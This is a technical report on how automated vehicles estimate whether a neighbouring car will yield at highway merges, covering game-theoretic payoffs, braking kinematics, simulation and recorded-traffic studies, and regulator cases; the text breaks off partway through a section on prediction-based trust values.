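# Trust estimation between autonomous vehicles: yielding, merging and braking when a partner does not cooperate

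## Merging traffic and the question of who gives way

Where two streams of traffic join, two vehicles will often be on course to reach the same stretch of road at the same moment, and one has to go second. Human drivers settle the order with small changes of speed, an indicator or sometimes a wave. An automated vehicle acts on a guess about what the other vehicle will do next. Trust estimation turns that guess into a *trust value* between 0 and 1, which the vehicle assigns to a particular neighbour and updates as it watches that neighbour move. If the value is high, the vehicle can head for a gap that is still opening, and if it is low, the vehicle hangs back or leaves itself more room.

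A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and can exchange messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment. A human-driven vehicle (HV) usually signals its intentions only with an indicator light. A vehicle's *partner* is the neighbouring CAV or HV with which it has to settle who goes first.

### The scene and its measurements

The question of who gives way is clearest at highway on-ramps, which are also dangerous. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a federal figure of nearly 30,000 highway merging collisions a year in the United States.

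A ramp vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in an acceleration lane that will soon end. A second vehicle is approaching from behind in the main lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If the ramp vehicle merges now, it will be 30 m in front of the second vehicle.

Those 30 m, measured from bumper to bumper, are the *gap*. The *time headway* is the time the rear vehicle needs to cover the gap at its present speed, which is 1 second for 30 m at 30 m/s. The *time to collision* is the time until the two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. It depends on the difference between their speeds, so a 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives 3 seconds. If the ramp vehicle had matched the main lane's 30 m/s before moving over, the headway would still be 1 second, but the vehicles would never meet at those speeds. *Jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures discomfort. A driver who builds up to braking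 at 2 m/s² over one second produces a jerk of 2 m/s³. Reaching the same braking in a fifth of a second produces 10 m/s³ and makes the passengers lurch.

Researchers mostly study merging traffic in simulation, where two standard models represent human drivers. The intelligent driver model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, computes a following vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is closing that gap. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes the second model, MOBIL, which lets a vehicle change lanes only if two conditions hold. The new follower must not have to brake too hard, and the vehicle's own gain in acceleration, plus its neighbours' gains and losses weighted by a "politeness factor", must exceed a threshold.

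Neither formula models negotiation. A plain IDM vehicle reacts only to whatever is ahead in its own lane, so it does not open a gap for a vehicle on the ramp or deliberately close one. A simulated driver refuses to give way only if the researcher has programmed it to, which matters for any result obtained with simulated partners.

### Two players with two choices each

The main-lane vehicle could in principle make room for a merging car by changing lanes. *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999), an early game-theoretic treatment, defined "giving way" as moving to the adjacent lane. Few drivers do this. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (Holley, D'sa and colleagues, 2024) extracted 4,113 vehicles from recordings of US and German highways, each of which was directly behind a merging car for more than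 five seconds and had a passing lane beside it. Only 3.3% changed lanes (2.3% at the American sites and 7.8% at the German ones), so vehicles usually have to resolve the merge by adjusting their speed.

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lets the automated vehicle choose between yielding and merging, and the main-lane vehicle between yielding and accelerating. It assumes that each vehicle interacts only with its immediate neighbours in the merging queue, because a payoff table covering every nearby vehicle would quickly grow too large to compute.

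Here is such a table for the running example, with illustrative numbers. The numbers show seconds lost, with the ramp vehicle's first, and emergency braking or a crash counts as 30 seconds.

| | Main-lane vehicle yields | Main-lane vehicle holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp vehicle merges ahead | 0, −2 | −30, −30 |
| Ramp vehicle drops back | −4, −4 | −2, 0 |

The worst result by far is for both vehicles to push on. Both waiting is less serious, but the vehicles slow down together without settling who goes first, and the merging vehicle has less ramp left. In the two good outcomes, one vehicle goes and the other yields, and neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and its best-known example is "chicken".

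The ramp vehicle's best move depends on *q*, its estimate of the probability that the main-lane vehicle will yield. Merging ahead loses 30(1 − *q*) seconds on average, because it goes wrong only when the main-lane vehicle holds its speed. Dropping back loses 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) seconds on average. The two losses are equal at *q* = 0.875. With the same road, speeds and gap, merging ahead is better at *q* = 0.9, where it loses 3 seconds and dropping back loses 3.8, but dropping back is better at *q* = 0.8, where it loses 3.6 seconds and merging ahead loses 6. If a conflict counts as a loss of 100 seconds instead of 30, the break-even estimate rises to about 0.96.

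The main-lane vehicle faces the same calculation with the roles swapped, and its best choice depends on what it expects the ramp vehicle to do. Kita's *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* models this situation. Each car picks its best action by forecasting the other's, and the solution uses *mixed strategies*, in which each car chooses its move with some probability. In the table above, that kind of equilibrium has each vehicle yielding seven times in eight. Both vehicles wait in about 77% of encounters and both push on in 1.6%. Only 22% end well, with one vehicle yielding while the other goes, and the average loss is 3.75 seconds per vehicle.

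One common remedy is to appoint a leader, as in a Stackelberg game, where one side moves first and the other responds. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several merging planners built this way. One of them, in which the merging vehicle leads, still depends on a guess about the partner because, according to the survey, it needs a reliable model of how the follower will respond.

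The problem is worse when both vehicles run the same software. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of automated vehicles from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots. Two vehicles with identical strategies in a symmetric position make the same choice at the same time, when one should go and the other yield. The paper proposes that each vehicle stay open to either one going first, and choose based on how the other behaves as the encounter unfolds.

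Some direct evidence suggests that merging goes better when a planner infers whether the other vehicle will yield. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests such a planner in an on-ramp merge. It had no collisions in 20 runs, while two comparison planners collided in 10% and 25% of theirs. The planner with the 10% rate was the slowest (11.5 seconds against 8.28) and kept about twice the distance after merging, so caution alone did not prevent collisions. But 10% of 20 runs is two collisions, which could be chance, and the average speeds were at most about 2.5 m/s, a jogging pace.

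Real merges are seldom as symmetric as the table. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive merges in linked simulators. Neither driver had right of way, and the two would collide if both kept their speed. The experimenters varied the starting positions and speeds over eleven conditions, with 90 trials in each. In five of the ten conditions where the starting positions or speeds differed, the same side went first every time, whoever was driving. In the condition where neither had an advantage, the split was close to even, the typical conflict took longest to resolve, and five trials ended in a collision, more than in any other condition. The experimenters conclude that differences between individual drivers matter only in a limited set of close cases. A trust value should be useful in those same cases, though the experiment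 was simpler than a real merge, since participants watched from above and did not steer, and a real ramp has rules of priority.

The experiment also suggests that the table does not describe how people think. Drivers chose an acceleration, held it, and reconsidered only when something prompted them to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they constantly calculate the best response. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) later reproduced this behaviour in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, using a model based on perceived risk and communication between the drivers, without assuming that they are rational.

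A game can still be a useful tool for calculation. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted one to 819 recorded vehicles without claiming that drivers solve games. In cross-validation, its path predictions were 0.33 m more accurate than those of a variant in which the vehicles did not respond strategically to one another. The gain is real but small compared with the model's error of 7.42 m on 96 vehicles kept out of the fitting.

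### Cooperation and defection

*Cooperation* here means doing what lets the partner complete its manoeuvre, such as slowing to open a gap. *Defection* means failing to cooperate when the partner expects it, whether deliberately or because of inattention or a fault.

The second definition depends on the expectation. If the ramp vehicle has already decided to drop back, a main-lane vehicle that keeps its speed is not defecting, because the two have reached one of the good outcomes. The term also differs from its use in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, whereas pushing on at a merge is better only if the other vehicle gives way.

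Most defection is not malicious. Qi and colleagues treat hostile behaviour as rare in traffic, reasonably, because each vehicle is pursuing its own journey and gains nothing by attacking others. But misunderstanding is common. Of the 530 Ohio drivers who answered *An Exploratory Survey of Drivers' Knowledge of Right of Way*, only 69.4% could pick out a vehicle that was merging correctly. Khakpour and colleagues note that drivers also differ widely in reaction time and willingness to yield, and their model allows for a delay of up to 3 seconds before a driver responds to another vehicle. In the running example, the time to collision is also 3 seconds. The vehicle on the ramp cannot tell whether a driver who fails to slow down has not yet reacted, has decided not to yield, or would gladly yield but has a lorry close behind.

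If a vehicle always yields, pedestrians can learn to claim priority every time. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a remedy for this problem with a real vehicle.

Wang and colleagues sorted recorded merges by whether the main-lane driver made room ("courteous") or closed the gap ("rude"), and found that merging drivers attended to different cues in the two cases. Siebinga and colleagues object that starting position and speed decide most outcomes and are not controlled in recorded traffic. Labels for character therefore need care, since some of the "rude" drivers may simply have been ahead.

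### Agreed and inferred cooperation

A vehicle can learn that its partner will cooperate either from a message the partner sends or by inferring it from the partner's motion.

The first way has a standard vocabulary. *J3216_202504 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from the engineering standards body SAE International, covers machine-to-machine messages that help an automated vehicle drive. It gives a coordinated merge as its example of a plan vehicles might agree on, and states that it does not imply automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe. *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), an entry in the EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy, ranks the standard's four classes by how much cooperation each entails.

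| Class | What the messages carry | In the running scene |
|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | The sender's present state and what its sensors detect | The main-lane vehicle broadcasts its speed, 30 m/s |
| B, intent-sharing | What the sender plans to do | The ramp vehicle announces that it will move over in three seconds |
| C, agreement-seeking | Proposals, acceptances and refusals | The ramp vehicle asks for a gap and the main-lane vehicle accepts |
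| D, prescriptive | A direction that the receiver carries out | A roadside unit orders the main-lane vehicle to slow down |

Classes A and B give the receiver information but do not oblige it to act. In the lane-change example of CCAM Taxonomy's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), one automated vehicle announces that it will move over and another slows to make room, though it does not have to. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains in its study of highway merging that the sender carries out its announced plan however the receiver responds.

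Even with Class C cooperation, a vehicle cannot be certain that its partner will do what it agreed to do. Under the definition in CCAM Taxonomy's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), a participant may depart from a planned action when circumstances require it, and all participants must keep driving competently whatever the others do. For example, the main-lane vehicle may accept a merge request, and then the car ahead of it brakes or a motorcycle enters the gap. A confirmation may also arrive late, or a sensor may fail. An acceptance is strong evidence that a gap will open, but the ramp vehicle still has to watch for the gap.

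Class D goes furthest. SAE's *J3256_202403 Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) applies it in a concept for merges directed from the roadside. This works only among vehicles that can carry out the orders, so a vehicle with a person at the controls cannot take part, according to CCAM Taxonomy's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025).

A CAV mainly has to infer whether an HV will cooperate, and it has little time to do so. Wang and colleagues define this period by the position of the merging vehicle. Before its front wheel crosses the lane boundary, the driver behind has only a vague idea of what it will do. Once its centre is over the boundary, the driver behind can no longer pass without a collision. Most of the competition over who goes first happens between these two moments.

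*Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) calls some cooperation "implicit" when vehicles send each other their planned trajectories or costs and infer agreement from them. In this report, *inferred* cooperation needs no messages.

### Two meanings of trust

Research on automated driving uses the word "trust" in two quite different ways. In the first, a vehicle estimates its neighbour's trustworthiness. *Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as the belief in the reliability and cooperative behaviour of other vehicles, and its simulated CAVs use it to decide how far to cooperate with each neighbour on an on-ramp.

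In the second, a person trusts a machine. *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers* (Ozkan and Ma, 2022) models a human driver who follows an automated vehicle and trusts it more when it moves as the driver expected. The automated vehicle then plans its speed partly to keep the driver's trust high. This trust is also a number that rises and falls, so the mathematics can look similar, but here the human is judging the vehicle. A vehicle that people trust in this sense may still be bad at predicting which of its neighbours will yield. From here on, "trust" means the vehicle's estimate unless stated otherwise.

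### Short encounters and hidden intentions

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and again, so a player who defects can be punished later. Vehicles on the road usually meet only once, for seconds, so the ramp vehicle cannot judge the main-lane vehicle by past encounters or deter it with the prospect of future ones. Papers on merging use "repeated game" in a narrower sense. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) repeats the yield-or-block game within a single encounter as the vehicles move, and starts over when a different vehicle becomes the partner.

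In a laboratory study, Siebinga and colleagues found that drivers mostly began with compatible moves, one speeding up as the other slowed, as though they already shared an idea of who would go first. But each pair merged together 110 times in a row, and the experimenters acknowledge that the drivers could have learned each other's habits.

The ramp vehicle's sensors measure positions and speeds, but they can't directly measure whether the partner's driver means to yield. That intention is *hidden state*, meaning it affects what happens next but no sensor reads it directly. Engineers call a decision problem with hidden state *partially observable*, and the usual approach is to estimate the hidden state from sensor readings over time.

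Reinforcement learning can produce a working decision rule without anyone writing it by hand. A program tries actions in simulation, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that bring more reward over the whole manoeuvre. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several vehicles learn at the same time, so each one's surroundings change as the others improve. Pan and colleagues train their CAVs this way. Each vehicle loses reward for following too closely, for jerk and for straying from its desired speed, and its reward also depends on how its neighbours fare. However, the simulated human drivers all follow IDM and MOBIL, so the CAVs learn to handle only the hidden intentions that those two formulas can produce. These do not include the intention of a driver who sees the gap and deliberately closes it.

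## What happens when an expected yield does not come

A ramp vehicle that expects another vehicle to yield keeps driving towards the end of its lane while it waits for a gap. If the gap does not open, it has less road to stop in than when it began to wait. *Over-commitment* means relying on cooperation that the vehicle has not secured until it is too late to escape comfortably. Pan and colleagues describe it as a failure of simulated vehicles that have no trust estimate. A vehicle can also fail by relying on no other vehicle and getting stuck.

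### From expectation to harsh braking

The ramp vehicle in the running example is travelling at 20 m/s and now has 100 m of lane left. To stop within a distance *d*, a vehicle at speed *v* needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). If the ramp vehicle brakes at once, it needs 400/200, or 2.0 m/s², which most passengers would find comfortable. Each second of delay uses up another 20 m.

| Braking begins after | Lane left | Deceleration needed |
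|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 60 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 40 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 4 s | 20 m | 10 m/s² |

After two and a half seconds, the vehicle can no longer avoid *harsh braking*, defined here as 4 m/s² or more. After four seconds, it would have to brake at slightly more than the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²). Tyres usually can't provide that much braking even on a dry road, so the vehicle either runs off the end of the lane or forces its way into traffic.

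*Commitment* is the point after which a vehicle can no longer abandon its manoeuvre with comfortable braking. With 2 m/s² as the limit of comfort, the ramp vehicle reaches that point with 100 m left, and it can pass it without any decision by its software, just by holding 20 m/s. If it instead accelerates at 2 m/s² from that point to match the main lane, after two seconds it is doing 24 m/s with 56 m left. Stopping then takes 5.1 m/s², compared with 3.3 m/s² if it had held 20 m/s for those two seconds.

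A ramp vehicle can detect a refusal to yield sooner by watching for the partner's deceleration than by waiting until the partner is alongside. The main-lane partner is 30 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. To slow to 20 m/s before touching the ramp vehicle, it must brake at 1.7 m/s² if it starts immediately, at 2.5 m/s² after one second and at 5 m/s² after two. If it has not begun to brake after two seconds, it can no longer yield comfortably, even if its driver wants to. After three seconds it is alongside. A ramp vehicle that notices the missing deceleration after one second can stop by braking at 2.5 m/s², but one that waits two seconds longer, until the partner is alongside, must brake at 5 m/s².

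The ramp vehicle may also be able to let the partner pass and merge behind it. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, and with cars 5 m long, the partner is clear after about four seconds. The ramp vehicle then has 20 m of lane, or one second of driving, to change lanes. If another car is following the partner closely, the ramp vehicle has no gap to merge into and no longer has room to stop.

### How one stop spreads upstream

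A hard stop also affects the vehicles behind. Suppose a second vehicle is following the first down the ramp at the same speed *v*, with a time headway of *h* seconds, and its driver takes *τ* seconds to react. If the vehicle in front stops at a deceleration of *a*₁, the follower can use that vehicle's stopping distance plus the gap between them, minus the road it covers before its driver reacts. The deceleration it needs, *a*₂, satisfies

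1/*a*₂ = 1/*a*₁ + 2(*h* − *τ*)/*v*.

Each vehicle must brake harder than the one ahead if the headway is shorter than the reaction time, and less hard if it is longer. At 20 m/s, with a headway of 1 second and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the last term is −0.05. If the first vehicle brakes at 5.0 m/s², the second needs 6.7 m/s² and the third needs 10, so the third probably crashes. If the first brakes at 2.5 m/s², the next three need 2.9, 3.3 and 4.0. With a 2-second headway, the last term is +0.05, and if the first vehicle brakes at 5.0 m/s², the next three need 4.0, 3.3 and 2.9.

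The formula also applies to the main lane when a ramp vehicle runs out of road and pushes in, forcing its partner to brake. It gives a worst case, because drivers who can see brake lights several cars ahead react sooner, and some will change lanes.

If the cars come to a standstill, the queue can persist after the vehicle that caused it has left. Stopped cars stand roughly 7.5 m apart, front bumper to front bumper, and each driver sets off about 1.5 seconds after the car ahead. The point at which cars start moving again therefore travels backwards at about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. As long as new cars join the rear at least as fast as cars leave the front, the queue continues and moves upstream as a stop-and-go wave. Drivers who reach it a few minutes later stop well upstream of the ramp, for no visible reason.

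### When relying on a yield is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that the partner yields. Suppose a successful merge gains *g* compared with waiting, a refused one costs *c* compared with waiting, and waiting counts as 0. Relying on the yield then brings *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive only when

*p* > *c*/(*g* + *c*).

In the payoff table of the previous section, *g* is 4 seconds and *c* is 28, so the threshold is again 0.875. It depends only on the ratio of the two stakes. If a refusal loses nine times as much as a success gains, the probability must always be above 0.9.

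On a ramp those stakes change every second. In a simple example, each stop loses points equal to the square of its deceleration, so braking at 2 m/s² loses 4 points and braking at 5 m/s² loses 25. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) penalises acceleration in this way when training simulated vehicles to merge. In the example, a successful merge earns 4 points and a refusal takes one second to show. The ramp vehicle can give up now or rely on the yield for one more second.

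| Lane left | Cost of giving up now | Cost if refused a second later | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4 | 6.3 | 0.22 |
| 80 m | 6.3 | 11.1 | 0.32 |
| 60 m | 11.1 | 25 | 0.48 |
| 40 m | 25 | 100 | 0.72 |

At 60 m, for example, a success beats giving up by 4 + 11.1 = 15.1 points and a refusal is worse than giving up by 25 − 11.1 = 13.9, so the break-even probability of success is 13.9/29 = 0.48. The penalty for giving up also grows as the lane shortens, which by itself would favour carrying on, but the penalty for a later refusal grows faster. With 20 m left, another second uses up the whole lane, so only certainty of success would justify carrying on. The points are illustrative and leave out the chance of a collision, which would raise every figure in the last column.

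The table also shows how a vehicle can over-commit without making any single bad decision. If its estimate stays at 0.5, it carries on at 100 m, at 80 m and, narrowly, at 60 m, then gives up at 40 m and has to brake at 5.0 m/s². The calculation wrongly assumed that one more second would show whether the partner would yield. A sound planner has to allow for a second that brings no new information, which in this example means giving up sooner.

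### The vehicle that waits too long

Under the same rule, a vehicle waits when its estimate is low. If the estimate is low for every neighbour, the vehicle waits every time, and waiting makes the next attempt harder.

A vehicle that enters the main lane at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² takes five seconds to reach 30 m/s. A follower that stays at 30 m/s gains 25 m on it in that time, so the gap must be at least 25 m to avoid contact. The 30 m gap in the running example would shrink to 5 m, a headway of a sixth of a second. If the vehicle first stops at the end of the ramp, the follower gains 225 m while it accelerates, so it needs a gap of 7.5 seconds instead of less than one second.

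Such gaps are rare in busy traffic. If 1,800 cars an hour pass at random intervals, the average wait for a 7.5-second gap is about 75 seconds. At 2,400 cars an hour, it is more than three and a half minutes. Cars in dense traffic are more evenly spaced than random intervals would make them, so real waits could be much longer, and a vehicle that accepts only such a gap may never merge. While it waits, it blocks the ramp, and the vehicles behind it have to stop too.

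Researchers in robot navigation call this the "frozen robot" problem. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, trace it to planners that require a single path to be safe against everything other road users might do. Their example is a three-way intersection where a human driver may either yield or turn left across the automated vehicle's path. A single plan that is safe in both cases makes the vehicle brake, even if the driver was always going to yield. Allowing a small probability of collision helps, but Mustafa and colleagues argue that planners that do this are still too cautious as long as one path has to cover both intentions. Planning only for the driver's most likely intention risks a collision when the driver does something else.

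*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) examines both failures in one experiment. In the driving simulator CARLA, a robot car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle, overtake on a highway, or turn right into an occupied lane. The other vehicle sometimes yielded and sometimes did not. Each planner drove 30 test runs of each task.

One planner, which the researchers call "overconfident", chose paths for both vehicles as if it could steer the other one. It reached its destination in 82 of 90 runs, but it was as quick as an expert and free of near-collisions in only 30. It came close to a collision every time the other vehicle did not yield. An "underconfident" planner looked for one fixed path that would work whether or not the other vehicle yielded, and ignored how its own movements could influence the other driver. It reached its destination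 in all 90 runs but was never as quick as the expert, because it always let the other vehicle go first. A planner that prepared a separate continuation for each response matched the expert in 82 runs.

The other vehicles followed scripts, so the experiment cannot show how often real drivers refuse to yield. It probably also understates the delay caused by freezing. The underconfident car only had to wait for one vehicle to pass, while a car at the end of a ramp may face a steady stream of traffic.

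### A refused gap in recorded traffic

Refusals to yield also appear in recordings of real traffic. Yan and Liu tested their trained driving program on merges from a US government dataset of vehicle movements on Interstate 80. In one merge, a human driver tried to move in front of a car numbered 1066, which did not yield, so the driver had to drop back and merge behind it. Starting from the same position, the program aimed for the gap behind that car from the beginning.

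Yan and Liu write that car 1066 "refuses to yield", but an inattentive driver would have left the same trace. They give no braking rate for the merging driver, so this is evidence of a refused gap but not of harsh braking. Traffic was also slow, with human drivers averaging 7.9 m/s over the 100 recorded merges in the test. A car can stop comfortably in 16 m at that speed but needs 100 m at 20 m/s, so the same refusal would have been much harder to handle at the higher speed.

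In a second recording, a driver aimed for a small gap, closed in on the car ahead and then had to brake abruptly. Here, too, the program chose a later gap. Over the 100 merges, it kept an average minimum distance of 11.5 m, compared with 9.5 m for the human drivers, and was about 10% slower. But the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, so they could not make room for the program or block it.

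Yan and Liu also simulated neighbours that did not react at all, to represent distracted or uncooperative drivers. In 500 merges among neighbours that held a constant speed, the program had 15.4 collisions on average over five training runs, or about 3%. It had none when the neighbours ran the same program or followed IDM. A second program, trained as the only learning vehicle among IDM vehicles, had 15.6 collisions in the same test. Training several vehicles together thus barely reduced collisions with neighbours that ignored the merging vehicle.

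Among the unresponsive neighbours, the jointly trained program's average speed also fell to 1.8 m/s, close to walking pace, compared with 5.7 m/s among IDM vehicles and 11.0 m/s among copies of itself. A vehicle that drives very slowly on average can still crash occasionally, because it may misjudge a few encounters.

### Hard braking by vehicles on the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, publishes its investigations and manufacturers' recall reports. Neither NHTSA nor the manufacturer attributed a hard stop to a partner that refused to yield in any of the 2025 and 2026 cases below. Most of the hard stops happened because software reacted to a danger that was not there or overreacted to a real one.

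NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) closed an inquiry into sudden braking by vehicles of the robotaxi company Zoox, concluding that the braking had contributed to four collisions. Three caused injuries, and each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. According to the chronology that Zoox filed with its recall, one of its test vehicles in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist beside it in April 2024, and a motorcyclist speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Neither incident involved a dispute over who should go first, but both show that needless hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision.

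A much larger case concerns driver assistance, where a person stays responsible for the driving. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers about 695,000 Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead and so no partner that could refuse to cooperate. The reported decelerations range from 1.5 m/s², which is comfortable, to 8.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, after reports had dropped from 45 in 2024 to 3 in the first half of 2026. The June 2026 incident in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) also involved no uncooperative partner. An empty vehicle drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene and braked hard.

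Crash totals are little help in finding out how often an expected yield does not come. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,437 crashes of light automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025 and found that 31% were rear-end collisions. That category does not distinguish a car that stopped abruptly for no reason from one that was waiting at a red light, and a harsh stop without contact does not count as a crash. Company logs may be more useful, since Zoox gave NHTSA a list of hard-braking events selected partly by rate of deceleration. Sorting such a list by what the software had predicted just before each stop would show how many stops happened when the software expected another road user to yield.

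The closest official match to a misjudged partner is a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns cars that creep out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stop. Above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would keep coming, and plan a path on that basis until it was too late to avoid a crash. Over-commitment in a merge usually means counting on a yield that never comes, whereas here the software expected the other car to keep moving and it stopped. In both cases, the vehicle commits to a confident prediction and discovers the error late. Speed also has the same effect in both, because a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from 40 mph and about 22 m from 30 mph.

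In the remaining case, the automated car itself failed to yield. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) opened an inquiry into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving Avride cars, all with a human operator on board. Some of the cars had changed lanes into the path of a neighbouring vehicle or into the vehicle itself, and NHTSA wrote of possible "inappropriate assertiveness". In August 2026, Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) recalled the software on 223 vehicles because the software could begin a merge without yielding properly to a vehicle in the next lane.

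Avride fixed the fault by restricting sideways manoeuvres and blocking a lane change whenever the software identifies a possible conflict. That should prevent the over-committed merges. But the block does not distinguish a neighbouring vehicle that is slowing to make room from one that is closing the gap, so if it is too sensitive, the car will wait for both.

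## How a vehicle judges from behaviour whether a neighbour will yield

A car that is slowing to make room and a car that is about to close the gap can look alike for the first second. Researchers use four main methods to tell them apart from the car's motion, and many planners combine these methods. If the neighbour is a CAV, the vehicle can also check the neighbour's messages against sensor readings, which the next section covers.

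| Method | Input | Computation | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | The neighbour's latest action | Apply a test for cooperation | 0 or 1 | Braking for some other reason counts as yielding |
| Prediction | The neighbour's recent motion | Generate many possible futures | The share of futures of each kind | Too many futures in which the neighbour gives way |
| Belief over driver types | Observed motion and a model of each type | Bayes' rule | A probability for each type | A driver who fits none of the types |
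| Probing | The response to a small move | Choose a revealing move, then update the belief | A firmer belief | The move uses up road or alters the neighbour's behaviour |

### A yes/no label for each action

In Trust-MARL, a CAV scores a neighbour's action at each time step as 1 if it "contributes to agent i achieving its goal", where agent i is the CAV, and as 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues give no measurable test for "contributes", so anyone who builds such a system has to supply one.

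On a ramp, the obvious sign that a main-lane partner will yield is braking. In the running example, the partner has to brake at 1.7 m/s² immediately to slow to the ramp vehicle's 20 m/s before hitting it. If the ramp vehicle counts braking of 1 m/s² or more as cooperation, a partner braking at 1.1 m/s² scores 1 and one braking at 0.9 m/s² scores 0, although neither is braking hard enough.

Sensor noise makes such a test less reliable. If each speed reading is typically off by 0.1 m/s, two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart give an acceleration that is typically off by 1.4 m/s², which is more than the threshold. Readings one second apart cut the error to 0.14 m/s², but the ramp vehicle covers 20 m in that second.

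Even a perfect measurement of braking does not reveal its cause. The partner may be slowing for a car ahead and have no intention of letting anyone in. One remedy is to use a car-following formula such as IDM to calculate how hard the partner would brake for the car ahead alone, and to count only the extra braking as cooperation. A driver who makes room by changing lanes, a reaction that Holley and colleagues model, may never brake and would then score 0.

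A classifier can learn from recorded traffic to judge whether a driver will yield. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) uses logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with learned weights and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The planner's threshold is a probability of 0.85, which corresponds to a total of 1.73. The inputs include both cars' speeds, the distance between them and the speed of the car ahead of the human driver. That last input helps the classifier distinguish a driver who is slowing to yield from one who is slowing because of the traffic ahead.

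Position and speed predict much of the outcome. In the human merging data used in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), a vehicle was more likely to go first the larger its projected headway advantage, meaning the lead it was on course to have. So a driver who would have arrived second anyway can look cooperative without having given anything up.

In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025), the automated vehicle starts a lane change, classifies the car behind it in the next lane as "yielding" or "passing", and moves over once that car's behaviour shows that it is yielding. The classification has no category for a driver who has not decided yet.

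### Predicting the neighbour's next moves

A vehicle can also judge a neighbour by predicting what it is likely to do next, in addition to observing what it has just done. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, derive a trust value from such predictions in four steps. By "trust" they mean the human driver's trust in the automated vehicle, but they estimate it from the driver's motion.

1. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries a memory of earlier steps through a sequence, predicts the human driver's acceleration. The software adds random variation to the prediction and adjusts the size of that variation as it observes the driver.
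2. By drawing the variation many times, the software generates many possible futures for the car.
3. It labels a future "forward" if the car gains more than a set distance or speed, "backward" if the car loses more than a set distance or speed, and "uncertain" if it does neither.
4. The trust value is 1 minus the share of uncertain futures. It starts at 0.5.

The formula therefore adds the forward and backward futures together, although the difference between them matters to a merging vehicle. The table shows four illustrative drivers with 100 sampled futures each.

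| Main-lane driver | Backward | Forward | Uncertain | TGLD trust value | Backward share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes room | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Closes the gap | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Equally likely to do either | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Hesitates | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

The formula measures decisiveness, so a driver who firmly closes the gap scores as high as one who makes room. An unpredictable driver can also score high, as the third row shows, because the formula counts a future as certain whether the car surges forward or drops back. For deciding whether to merge ahead, the share of futures in which the car drops back would be a better trust value.

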